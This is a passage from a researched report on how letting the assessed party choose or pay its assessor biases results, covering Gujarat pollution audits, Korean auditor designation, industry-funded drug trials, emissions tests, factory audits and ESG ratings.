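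The readings for airborne particles suggest that auditors were inventing numbers as well as lowering real ones. Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% were. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who only wanted to please their clients had no reason to make a clean plant look dirtier, but those who hadn't measured anything could write down a number just under the limit, which was less likely to attract attention than a very low one.

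The new rules didn't end this practice. At the plants they covered, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report, and the dirtiest plants may have been the least likely to file one. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the reporting plants to resemble the full sample, the estimated reduction in false passes under the new rules fell from 23 percentage points to 19.

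### The same auditors under both sets of rules

The researchers invited every certified auditor to work under the new rules and got more applicants than they needed. If the better auditors had volunteered, the reports would have become more accurate even if no auditor had changed how they worked.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new rules. The difference across all firms was smaller, at 15 points, so better auditors working under the new rules don't explain the result. Higher fees that let firms do better work in general don't explain it either, because firms could have spent the extra money on all their audits.

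The comparison within firms has two weaknesses. First, it relies on what auditors reported. When Duflo and colleagues used the smaller set of readings with matching back-checks, the estimate was similar in size to the one across all firms but too imprecise to rule out no effect. Second, an audit firm may employ several teams and could have sent the most careful one wherever it expected a back-check, although that would still be a response to the new rules.

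In Gujarat, striking off the worst audit firms would have removed some that reported much more honestly as soon as their incentives changed. This matters because regulators often blame false reports on a few dishonest firms.

### Why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. The decline came mainly from water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

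The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly those far above it. One reason is that an honest audit was a serious threat only to very dirty plants. The regulator's own records show that it threatened closure or ordered the power cut in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, and in over 70% of cases where the reading was more than ten times the limit.

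A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules account for part of the 0.21. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine because the same plants had bad records before the experiment. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, but their cost estimate leaves out the expense of running pollution controls.

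### Which part of the reform worked?

The four parts were introduced together, and there were too few plants to test each one alone. The parts also depend on one another. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses one, it can choose a lenient one. If the regulator back-checks some reports but plants still do the hiring, auditors known for leniency can still win work. Without back-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing results.

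At the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, auditors' readings at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations. The readings had been falling until then, probably because the plants were getting cleaner, and there was no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that paying for accuracy made reports more honest, but the evidence is weaker than the main result because the bonus started at all the plants under the new rules at the same time.

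Back-checks alone may also reduce false reports, without any change in who pays the auditor. The colleges made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, where clients still chose and paid their auditors. Auditors who had just had a client back-checked in this way became more accurate at such plants. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The higher fee alone probably did little. Taking the measurements properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit for an auditor who had been skipping them, while the new fee was only about 21,000 rupees above the old average. On those figures, an auditor earned slightly less from an honest audit under the new rules than from a fake one under the old rules. The higher fee made honest audits affordable, but an auditor who expected no checks would still have earned more by faking them.

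Gujarat was also an extreme case. Auditors there routinely sold reports for less than the tests cost, so almost any serious reform should have helped. The same reforms would probably achieve less in a market where most assessors already carry out the assessments they are paid for.

### Did the reform last?

The regulator kept the changes and extended them to the whole state. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study, the regulator approved the changes in 2012 and issued a revised audit scheme in January 2015, with random assignment, a fee set in advance, and rechecks by academic auditors. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, describes software introduced in March 2015 that assigns auditors automatically, so that neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits which plant.

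During the experiment, plants paid nothing for their audits because the researchers had raised the money in the central pool. Under the permanent scheme, plants pay a fixed amount but have no control over who audits them or what the audit costs. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL mentions the bonus for accuracy when describing the permanent scheme.

They also don't give back-check results from later years, so it isn't clear whether the audits have stayed accurate. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect could fade, for instance if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

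In August 2025, India introduced national rules for environmental audits that adopt part of the Gujarat design. The rules (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025) call for random assignment and bar auditors from having a financial interest in the projects they audit. But they leave the fee and the method of payment to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the company behind the project) among an auditor's tasks, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. In *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025), Mongabay India interprets the rules as allowing industries to hire auditors to check their compliance.

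Enforcement may be a bigger problem. Mongabay India reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at India's state pollution boards were vacant in early 2025. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution only where a penalty was likely. A board with half its posts vacant may not be able to follow up on the reports it receives.

### South Korea's auditor designation

In South Korea, under a practice called auditor designation, the financial regulator chooses a company's auditor for a set period, but the company still pays. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (Kim and Yi, 2009) describes the original form, which applied to companies with strong reasons to manipulate their profits. These companies had to replace their auditor with the designated one and keep it, typically for one to three years.

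In 2020 South Korea added periodic designation, which applies mainly to listed companies, even those not suspected of wrongdoing. The company chooses its own auditor for six years, then the regulator chooses for the next three. Of the 1,971 companies that had designated auditors in 2025, only 525 had them under the periodic rule, according to Asia Business Daily's *1,971 Companies Had Designated Auditors Last Year...Up for Third Consecutive Year* (2026). The others had them for specific reasons. For example, 475 were preparing to list their shares, and 381 had failed to appoint an auditor.

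If the threat of dismissal makes auditors lenient, accounts should improve when auditors are designated. Kim and Yi found that they did. Discretionary accruals were lower at companies with designated auditors than at companies that chose their auditors freely or companies that had changed auditors voluntarily.

In *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021) found no improvement in audit quality when regulators chose the auditor. They measured quality by the size of discretionary accruals, the hours auditors worked, how often auditors modified their opinions, and how often companies met or beat profit benchmarks. They conclude that the client's power to hire and fire auditors may not threaten their independence.

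### Why the Korean studies disagree

Kim and Yi compared companies that had a designated auditor with other companies, while Bae, Choi and Kallapur compared the same companies in years with and without one. Both comparisons can mislead, because under the original rule the regulator designated auditors for companies it already had reason to worry about.

Comparing different companies could make designation look better than it is. Suppose a company inflates this year's profit by counting some of next year's sales early. Next year's accounts will be missing those sales, so the company's accruals will fall even if the auditor does nothing. If the regulator designates a new auditor between the two years, that auditor will appear to have restrained the managers. Companies that changed auditors voluntarily are an imperfect benchmark, since some may have been looking for a more lenient auditor.

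However, comparing a company with itself in other years could hide a real effect. Suppose its discretionary accruals are normally 1% of assets but would reach 5% in a year when it is struggling to satisfy its lenders. The regulator designates an auditor for that year, and the auditor holds the figure down to 1%. The accruals are then the same in both periods, even though the auditor has prevented most of the manipulation.

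The two studies also measure accruals differently. Kim and Yi tested whether designation reduces accruals that raise profits. Bae, Choi and Kallapur used the absolute size of accruals, which treats overstatements and understatements alike. If a designated auditor forces a company to write down doubtful assets, so that discretionary accruals go from 3% of assets to −3%, the first measure falls by 6 percentage points while the second doesn't change.

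The periodic rule is a cleaner test because most companies come under it when their six years run out, not because they are in trouble. *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation, Voluntary Auditor Appointments* (2025) found that audit quality rose after the rule took effect, relative to companies without a designated auditor. The rise was clearest where auditors put in more effort. Quality fell again after the designation ended, especially from the last designated year to the next.

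But a designated auditor is normally also new to the company. The 2025 study found no significant difference overall between designated companies and companies that had freely chosen their auditors when the auditors had served for the same length of time. Designated companies still did better if their auditors had put in more effort.

The study found no difference between companies that changed auditors because a designation had ended and companies that changed for other reasons, so the decline in quality after designation may not mean that companies went back to lenient auditors. Any new auditor has to learn the business, which may explain part of the decline, but it can't explain all of it because quality had risen when the designated auditor was new.

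Extra work by the auditor is probably the explanation that best fits these results. In the 2025 study, designation came with higher fees and longer hours, and the gains were largest where auditors worked hardest. Extra work would also help explain the earlier result, since Bae, Choi and Kallapur found no increase in hours among the companies they studied. Removing the client's choice may therefore help mainly when the auditor also has the time and money to investigate more thoroughly.

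*The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions* (2020) offers somewhat more support for designation. In this study, Korean auditors decided whether an invented company should record a loss on an asset. The results suggest that designation may make auditors less willing to accept aggressive accounting and more likely to agree with each other. But because the company was invented, the auditors had no fee to lose.

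None of these studies has anything like Gujarat's back-checks, so the Korean evidence can't rule out either a modest benefit or none.

### The cost of designation and the 2025 exemptions

Korean companies have complained that designation makes audits more expensive. Some of the extra money pays for extra work, but some may reflect the auditor's stronger bargaining position, since the company can't ask another firm for a lower price once the regulator has named one. Gujarat avoided this problem by fixing the fee in advance.

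In May 2025 the government offered a three-year deferral of periodic designation to companies that regulators judge to have excellent accounting and audit governance, according to Asia Business Daily's *"Auditor Designation Deferral" for Companies with Excellent Accounting and Audit Governance* (2025). Such a company chooses its own auditor for nine years before the regulator chooses for three, so it has a designated auditor a quarter of the time instead of a third. An evaluation committee scores applicants on 17 criteria covering matters such as the independence of the company's audit function and how openly it appoints its auditor.

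This saves money for the companies that probably need designation least, if the committee can identify them. But companies may learn to satisfy the criteria only on paper. Anyone who has been an outside director of the applicant, or has sold it legal or accounting advice, can't take part in evaluating it.

Despite the exemptions, the number of South Korean companies with designated auditors has risen for three years in a row, most recently from 1,859 in 2024 to 1,971 in 2025. The increase came from designations for specific reasons, while periodic designations fell slightly, from 530 to 525.

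### Choosing and paying in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a single power, such as the power to hire the auditor, more cleanly than the changes in Gujarat and South Korea did. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?* (Mayhew and Pike, 2004), participants played managers, investors and auditors in small markets. Managers hired and fired the auditor in some markets, and investors did in others. The researchers could see what each auditor knew, so they could count violations of independence directly. Auditors committed significantly fewer violations when investors did the hiring, and the fall in violations increased the total gains from trade.

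Real investors are numerous and scattered, so someone else would usually have to choose the auditor for them. Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, tested a version in which an independent third party hired the auditor on the investors' behalf. Audit quality rose even when the third party picked auditors at random, and rose further when the third party considered their past accuracy. The researchers also told auditors that they were working for the investors, which may explain part of the improvement.

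*Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, by Pensamiento and Valdés, describes an experiment designed to separate the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying. It was modelled on inspections of suppliers' working conditions and other social practices. Each auditor saw partial information about whether a firm's practices were good or bad, then reported them as one or the other. In one version, the firm chose the auditor and paid the fee. In another, the firm paid, but the researchers matched auditors and firms at random. In a third, the firm neither chose the auditor nor paid.

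According to the online appendix by Pensamiento and Valdés, auditors gave favourable reports 74% of the time when the firm both chose and paid them, 60% when it only paid them, and 64% when it did neither. Payment alone therefore had no visible effect.

In a second study, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant overall, with favourable reports in 69%, 64% and 62% of cases across the three versions. The differences were concentrated in cases where the information made bad practices more likely than good ones. In those cases, auditors gave a favourable report 42% of the time if the firm had chosen and paid them, and about 20% of the time in the other two versions.

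The firms could see each auditor's record, and 85% said they preferred auditors who gave favourable reports more often. In the first study, auditors who had done so more than 80% of the time were picked by the firm that chose first in 65% of rounds, compared with 34% to 42% for stricter auditors. An auditor could therefore win that firm's business by being lenient, without any threat or explicit deal.

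Pensamiento and Valdés conclude that stopping suppliers from choosing their auditors might be enough, even if suppliers still pay them. But their experiment tested only a fixed fee of 60 tokens, and firms couldn't reduce it, delay it or offer more work later. Gujarat's permanent scheme comes close to this, since plants pay a fixed amount to an auditor they didn't pick. An ordinary client that negotiates its fee has much more influence over the auditor. Most of the players in the experiment were also about 20 years old and had no business to protect.

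### Making companies change auditors

Mandatory rotation is a milder remedy, in which the company still chooses and pays its auditor but has to replace it after a fixed number of years. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen supported it when Congress was drafting the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Congress left it out of the final law. The European Union has required listed companies to change audit firms since 2016, normally after ten years, though member states can allow longer.

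In theory, rotation works by limiting how much future income an auditor can lose. The auditor in the earlier example loses $200,000 in its first year with a client and earns $100,000 in each later year. With a ten-year limit, it still has $800,000 to lose at the end of its second year, so a threat to dismiss it remains serious until near the end of the contract. A three-year limit would weaken the threat much sooner, but the auditor would then only break even, so it would have to charge more at the start.

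Rotation also brings in an auditor who knows less about the company. Most older studies concluded that this loss of knowledge outweighed any gain in independence, or at least that changing firms had no clear benefit. Some later research is more favourable to rotation. But many of these studies inferred the effect of rotation from how long auditors had served at companies that were free to keep them. A company that changes auditors by choice may be in trouble or may want a more lenient one, so its accounts don't show what would happen if every company had to change.

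*The Impact of the Auditor Selection Process and Audit Committee Appointment Power* (2018) points out that rotation may also fail if managers can still influence who comes next. An auditor near the end of its term has nothing more to gain from the current client, but it still needs other companies to hire it. Gujarat's rotation rule limited audit firms to three years in a row at any plant throughout the experiment. Under the old rules, firms still had good reason to be known as lenient, because the next plant could choose its own auditor.

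## Do drug trials funded by the manufacturer report better results?

Drug trials are usually much more careful than Gujarat's pollution audits, in which many auditors reported measurements they had probably never taken. Researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a comparison treatment, and in a double-blind trial neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them know who is getting which. But the company that sells the drug often pays for the trial, and may also design it, analyse the data and decide whether to publish the results. Drug trials can therefore show how a payer influences results even when the measurements are sound.

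Companies pay for most trials, partly because few others can afford to. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites estimates that industry funds about 70% of trials and that a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. Company staff often take part too. *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials* (Scimex) reports that among 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, 59% had authors from industry and 47% had industry analysts.

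### The gap between company trials and others

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a Cochrane review, examined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked well (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For example, if half of the other studies found that the product worked well, about 64% of the industry-sponsored ones would. The conclusions of industry-sponsored studies also agreed less often with their own results.

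Reviewers of medical evidence routinely check trials for flaws, such as whether doctors could predict which treatment the next patient would get or whether too many patients dropped out. Cochrane found that industry-sponsored studies did better on blinding and no worse on the other checks. Someone who relied only on these checks would have no reason to discount a company's trial.

Companies and universities test different drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that company money changed the results. Oostrom found that companies fund trials of more effective psychiatric drugs, but also test them against weaker competitors.

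### Trials of the same treatment

Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing trials within a meta-analysis, since those trials all address roughly the same question. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight such studies, covering 2,725 trials. They measured exaggeration with a ratio of odds ratios. If independent trials found that a drug reduced the odds of a heart attack by 20% (an odds ratio of 0.80), a ratio of 0.90 would mean that commercially funded trials of the same drug found a 28% reduction (0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72).

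The overall ratio was 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06, so there may have been no exaggeration. But the result depended on how the studies assessed funding. The ratio was 1.06, which suggests no exaggeration, in studies that considered only whether a company had paid. It was 0.88, which suggests some exaggeration, in studies that considered whether the funder was likely to have influenced the trial. This difference suggests that control over the trial matters more than the money. The researchers had planned the comparison in advance, which makes it more credible, though they say it needs confirmation.

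A larger project, COMFIT, has assembled data on 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) reports a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), based on about a fifth of the data.

Some researchers doubt that there is a general effect. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that the idea of funding bias should be abandoned because one can't assume that industry studies produce different results. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 hand-surgery trials, found no link between conflicts of interest and results that favoured the funder. Funding is a poor reason to dismiss any particular trial, but the hand-surgery review is weak evidence against an exaggeration of around 10%, because 178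 trials are probably too few to detect one.

### The same two drugs with different sponsors

Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs. The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and later paid for trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. With so few trials, a gap at least this favourable to Wyeth would happen by chance about one time in eight. Oostrom therefore looked for the same pattern across psychiatric drugs.

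The main analysis covers 509 published double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial or had other ties to the trial, such as an employee among its authors. The statistical model compares each drug's results when it was sponsored with its results when it was not, in trials against the same alternative.

For example, in trials of the antidepressant paroxetine that involved its maker, 47% of patients on the drug responded, meaning that their depression score fell by at least half, compared with 31% on placebo. In trials without its maker, 25% responded, compared with 23% on placebo. Paroxetine beat placebo by 16 percentage points with its maker involved and by 2 points without.

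Across all the drugs, sponsorship raised a drug's measured advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective drug in their trial, compared with an average likelihood of 39%.

The effect varies with the method and the trials included. It fell to 0.14 after adjusting for how long the drug had been approved, and to 0.10 when larger trials counted for more. For antipsychotics alone, it was 0.09 and not statistically significant. It rose to 0.25 when Oostrom used only trials funded by different companies, which is expected if each company's trials favoured its own drug.

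*Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs for the acute treatment*, the 2018 meta-analysis from which Oostrom took the antidepressant trials, found no substantial difference in response rates by industry funding. However, few of its trials had non-industry funding, and many didn't disclose who had paid. It also included unpublished trials, which Oostrom's main estimate leaves out.

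### Favourable designs or missing trials?

A sponsor can get better published results by designing trials that favour its drug, or by publishing only the trials that go well. Oostrom tested for favourable designs by adjusting for the trials' size, length and dosage, and for their patients' age, sex, drop-out rate and severity of illness. This reduced the sponsorship effect only from 0.17 to 0.16.

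Oostrom also used these features to predict how well each drug would do. Differences in design explained about 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the margin of error runs from −38% to 45%. Sponsors may also have chosen features that helped their drugs but aren't in the data, such as how closely doctors monitored the patients.

The evidence for selective publication is stronger. Oostrom, who had results from 77 unpublished trials, found that a result one standard deviation better made publication about 15 percentage points more likely for sponsored drugs. For unsponsored drugs, the increase was 3 points and not statistically significant.

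To estimate how much of the effect this explains, Oostrom added unpublished trials back into the data. Nobody knows how many are missing, so the answer depends on an assumption:

| Unpublished trials added | Share of all trials unpublished | Fall in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|---|
| The 77 known ones | 13% | 20% |
| Four for each known one | 38% | about 50% |
| Three for every published trial | about 75% | about 90% |

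Oostrom bases the highest estimate on the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, where 23% of the antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010 had results in the sample. This estimate probably overstates how many are missing. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) counts results from any source, including the registry. It found results for 72 of 96 antidepressant trials registered in advance between 2008 and 2016, and for 25 of 56 older trials registered late.

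All these estimates also depend on the missing trials resembling the 77 known ones. A safer estimate is therefore that selective publication accounts for about half of the sponsorship effect, rather than 90%. The rest could come from unrecorded design choices, manipulated data or chance.

### What the regulator saw and what doctors could read

A more direct way to measure selective publication is to compare journal articles with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company seeking approval for a drug must report all its mid- and late-stage trials of that drug to the FDA, including those it never publishes. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) made this comparison for 16 antidepressants in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*.

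The clearest case is the antidepressant vilazodone, which has seven trials in the FDA's files. Journals published the two positive trials, but Turner and colleagues found none of the five negative ones in a journal.

Companies can also make a negative trial look positive when they publish it, for instance by reporting a different outcome first. For 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2002, journals reported only 11% of the negative trials in line with the FDA's verdict. For four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013, they did so for 47% of the negative trials and all 15 positive ones. The newer drugs' average benefit over placebo was 0.29 standard deviations in journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, a gap half as large as the one for the older drugs.

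Oostrom calculates that removing the sponsorship effect could cut the approval rate for the drugs studied from 77% to 70%. But if much of the effect comes from withholding trials from journals, it shouldn't mislead the FDA, which sees those trials. It is more likely to mislead doctors and patients who rely on journals.

### Did preregistration help?

Preregistration makes it harder to hide a trial or change its main outcome after seeing the data. In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register new trials publicly before enrolling patients. A 2007 US law also required results to be posted for many trials.

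Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. The effect was close to zero in preregistered trials and 0.19 in the others, but this difference is only weakly significant, and only 12% of the sample was preregistered. Other pressures to publish were growing over the same period, so the decline can't be attributed to preregistration alone.

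*Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) looked for signs of manipulation in 4,810 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a result at least as strong would occur less than 5% of the time if the drug made no difference. Honest reporting shouldn't produce a sudden jump in the number of results at that threshold. Among trials registered after they had started, p-values just below 0.05 were 54% more common than those just above it. Preregistered trials showed no detectable jump.

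More honest sponsors might be more likely to preregister, so Decker and Ottaviani compared preregistered trials with other trials by the same sponsor. Among results with p-values between about 0.03 and 0.08, those from preregistered trials were still 10 to 12 percentage points less likely to be statistically significant. These estimates are imprecise, and they shrink when the range of p-values is wider.

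This is good evidence that preregistered results are more trustworthy, but it doesn't show whether company funding biases results, because the study didn't compare company-funded trials with others. The study also covers only trials that posted exact p-values, fewer than a tenth of those eligible.

### Weak enforcement

Many researchers still don't register their trials in advance or report the main outcome they registered. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Researchers had registered 69 of them in advance, and 24 of those reported a main outcome that differed substantially from the registered one. Only 37 of the 130 (28%) were registered in advance and had no substantial discrepancy.

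*Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, by Nelson, Tse and colleagues, found better compliance in a subset of 100 trials that gave a registration number, with 23% registered late. It found no substantive difference between industry and other funders.

The US law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for failing to post trial results, but by April 2023 the FDA had issued only four notices of non-compliance and collected no fines, according to Decker and Ottaviani.

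Companies now often register trials and report results more reliably than other sponsors. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (2025) followed 347 trials and found that 92% of industry-sponsored trials were preregistered, compared with 77% of the others. Results were unavailable for 8% of the industry trials and 34% of the others. A university that doesn't publish a trial also leaves a gap in the evidence, but that gap favours one drug only if the decision not to publish depended on the result.

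### What registration can't fix

A company can preregister a trial, follow the plan and publish everything, and still get a flattering result by choosing a comparison that favors its drug. It can test the drug against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats existing treatments, or give patients too low a dose of a rival drug. Oostrom's estimate of 0.17 doesn't include the benefit of choosing a weak rival, because it compares trials of the same pair of drugs.

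*Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* describes a survey of trials in three major medical journals. Industry-funded trials were more likely to be blinded and to post their results, but also more likely to use placebo comparisons.

The choice of patients can also affect a trial's result. Oostrom describes a trial published in 2001 with funding from Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft. It found that St John's wort, a herbal remedy, was not effective for major depression. An earlier review without a sponsor had found that it helped with mild to moderately severe depression. Critics objected that the patients in the Pfizer-backed trial were seriously depressed, and that even the remedy's advocates didn't expect it to help them. The trial's result may have been correct for those patients, and preregistration wouldn't have made them more representative.

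Registering a trial also doesn't stop its funder from controlling the data. *Conclusions of clinical trials assessing monoclonal antibodies and sponsored by pharmaceutical industry* examined 82 trials of monoclonal antibodies, a type of drug used against cancer and other diseases. The funder kept rights over the data and publication in 71% of them. Results favoured the drug in 81% of the trials where the funder had these rights and in 63% of the others, but with so few trials the difference could be due to chance.

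*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a current guideline on what trial reports should contain, asks researchers to describe the funder's exact role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of a trial. One of its examples is the report of a trial funded by the drug company Merck, which states that the company had a role in designing the trial, collecting, analysing and interpreting the data, and writing the report.

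## Does the pattern hold in other inspections and ratings paid for by the client?

Conflicts of interest over who pays the assessor also arise in many smaller markets. The five below differ in who chooses the assessor and who pays, and some of the comparisons showed no bias.

| What is assessed | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust emissions of cars in New York State | The car's owner | The car's owner, at a price the state fixes |
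| Working conditions in factories | Usually the brand that buys the goods | The brand or the factory |
| Companies' environmental and social record | Nobody, as raters decide whom to cover | Mostly investors |
| Value of US homes | The mortgage lender | The mortgage lender |
| Safety of British building products | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |

### Emissions tests and nearby rivals

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million emissions tests that 11,423 businesses, mostly garages, carried out in New York State between 2007 and 2010. A test cost about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, and garages weren't allowed to compete on price. Garages earned far more from repairs than from tests. Servicing and repairing one model of Jeep, for example, cost its owner an estimated $2,200 a year. Failing a car might bring in a repair job, but the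 owner could also take the car to another garage. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

The researchers counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and controlled for the neighbourhood and each car's model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, this means a little over one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a garage had five or six rivals.

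Pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby at 442 of the test sites, which belonged to organisations such as police departments and utilities. These organisations tested only their own vehicles and had no customers to lose. If pass rates rose elsewhere because neighbouring garages learned from each other or shared equipment, rather than because they cheated, they would probably have risen at these sites too.

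The difference between older and newer cars gives stronger evidence of cheating. The inspector reads fault codes from the car's computer. A mechanic can erase the codes, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has had time to check the car again. Cars built in 2000 or earlier could pass with two of these indicators unset, while newer cars could have only one, so the trick was harder to use on them. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones.

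New garages responded most to competition. In their first year, each nearby rival raised their pass rate by about 0.29 points, compared with 0.07 for established garages. About three-quarters of new garages stopped testing within two years, so they had less future income to lose if the state caught them. With no rivals nearby, however, new garages were stricter than established ones.

Competition among garages therefore seems to have much the same effect as competition among issuer-paid rating agencies. But nearby rivals explain only a small part of the leniency. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. The average test took place at a garage with 1.6 rivals within two blocks, and that competition would account for fraudulent passes of only about 2% of failing cars. Those estimates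 come largely from an older test that was easier to fake, but the difference is too large for that to explain all of it. Owners can also drive further than two blocks to find a lenient garage.

### Factory audits

Many clothing, toy and electronics brands have their suppliers' factories audited for problems such as child labour, underpayment and blocked fire exits. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined 16,795 such audits, which a single company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The brand paid for some audits and the factory or its agent paid for others, and the brand nearly always decided who would pay.

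When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported about 8% fewer violations, or roughly 6 instead of 6.5. This compares audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain the gap. But nobody re-inspected the factories to check the reports, so the lower count could be correct if brands tended to make factories pay once conditions improved. Interviews at the auditing company suggested that brands didn't decide who paid on this basis, but Short and colleagues can't rule out some other difference between the two kinds of audit.

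Payment alone had no visible effect in Pensamiento and Valdés's laboratory experiment. In the factory study, the factories mostly didn't choose their auditors either, yet auditors still reported less when the factory paid. One possible reason is that a real factory can offer an auditor more work later.

Who carried out the audit mattered about as much as who paid for it:

- Each extra training course taken by the best-trained member of the team added 0.14 reported violations. Four courses therefore made about as much difference as having the brand pay.
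- Teams of men and women reported 7% more violations than all-male teams.
- Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, even after the researchers allowed for the improvement that factories usually show from one audit to the next.
- Unannounced visits and auditors with graduate degrees made no statistically significant difference.

In *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Short and Toffel argue that these results are a reason to rotate auditors and to stop having factories pay for their own audits. Better training would probably meet less resistance and, judging by these figures, could do as much good.

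### Environmental and social ratings

ESG ratings grade a company's environmental, social and governance record. Investors pay for most of them, so a rater normally has little to gain from pleasing the companies it rates. In 2019, Moody's bought a majority stake in the rater Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought the ratings business of RobecoSAM. Many of the companies these raters graded were already paying Moody's or S&P for credit ratings, so the raters now had something to gain from pleasing them.

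Li, Lou and Zhang (2024), in *Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings*, compared more than 25,000 ESG ratings from before and after Moody's and S&P bought ESG rating agencies. After the purchases, the ESG scores of companies that paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings rose by about 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move a company from the median to about the 57th percentile. The increase was larger for companies that did more business with Moody's or S&P.

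Under their new owners, the raters' scores became worse at predicting later news about a company's ESG record. They should have become better if the raters had raised them because of reassuring information from the owners' credit analysts. The higher scores helped clients sell more green bonds (bonds that fund environmental projects) and the agencies keep their credit-rating business.

Both agencies denied deliberately inflating scores, according to The Business Times' *Credit ratings clients of Moody's, S&P had better ESG scores*. Moody's said that its ESG assessments were independent of its credit ratings, and S&P pointed to its policies for separating the two businesses. Li and colleagues don't know how the scores came to rise, so their results don't show that anyone ordered the increase. But the results do suggest that the agencies' safeguards didn't fully work.

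Shared ownership may have a similar effect to shared clients. *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* found that companies received higher scores from a rater when the two shared a large owner. The companies whose scores had been raised went on to have worse ESG records.

### An auditor that did not favour its clients

In China, the accounting firm Deloitte rates companies' ESG records and also audits some of them. *Navigating New Waters* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Deloitte's ratings with those of eight other raters from 2020 to 2022 and found no sign that Deloitte scored its audit clients higher. Deloitte's ratings also predicted later accidents, pollution and other incidents better for its audit clients than for other companies. Guo and colleagues think this is because auditors visit a client's sites and see its internal documents.

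This is good evidence that a commercial tie can improve an assessor's information, but weaker evidence that Deloitte's scores were unbiased, because the sample included only 125 yearly observations of its audit clients. The margin of error allows for a bias of up to half a standard deviation, about three times the effect Li and colleagues found at Moody's and S&P.

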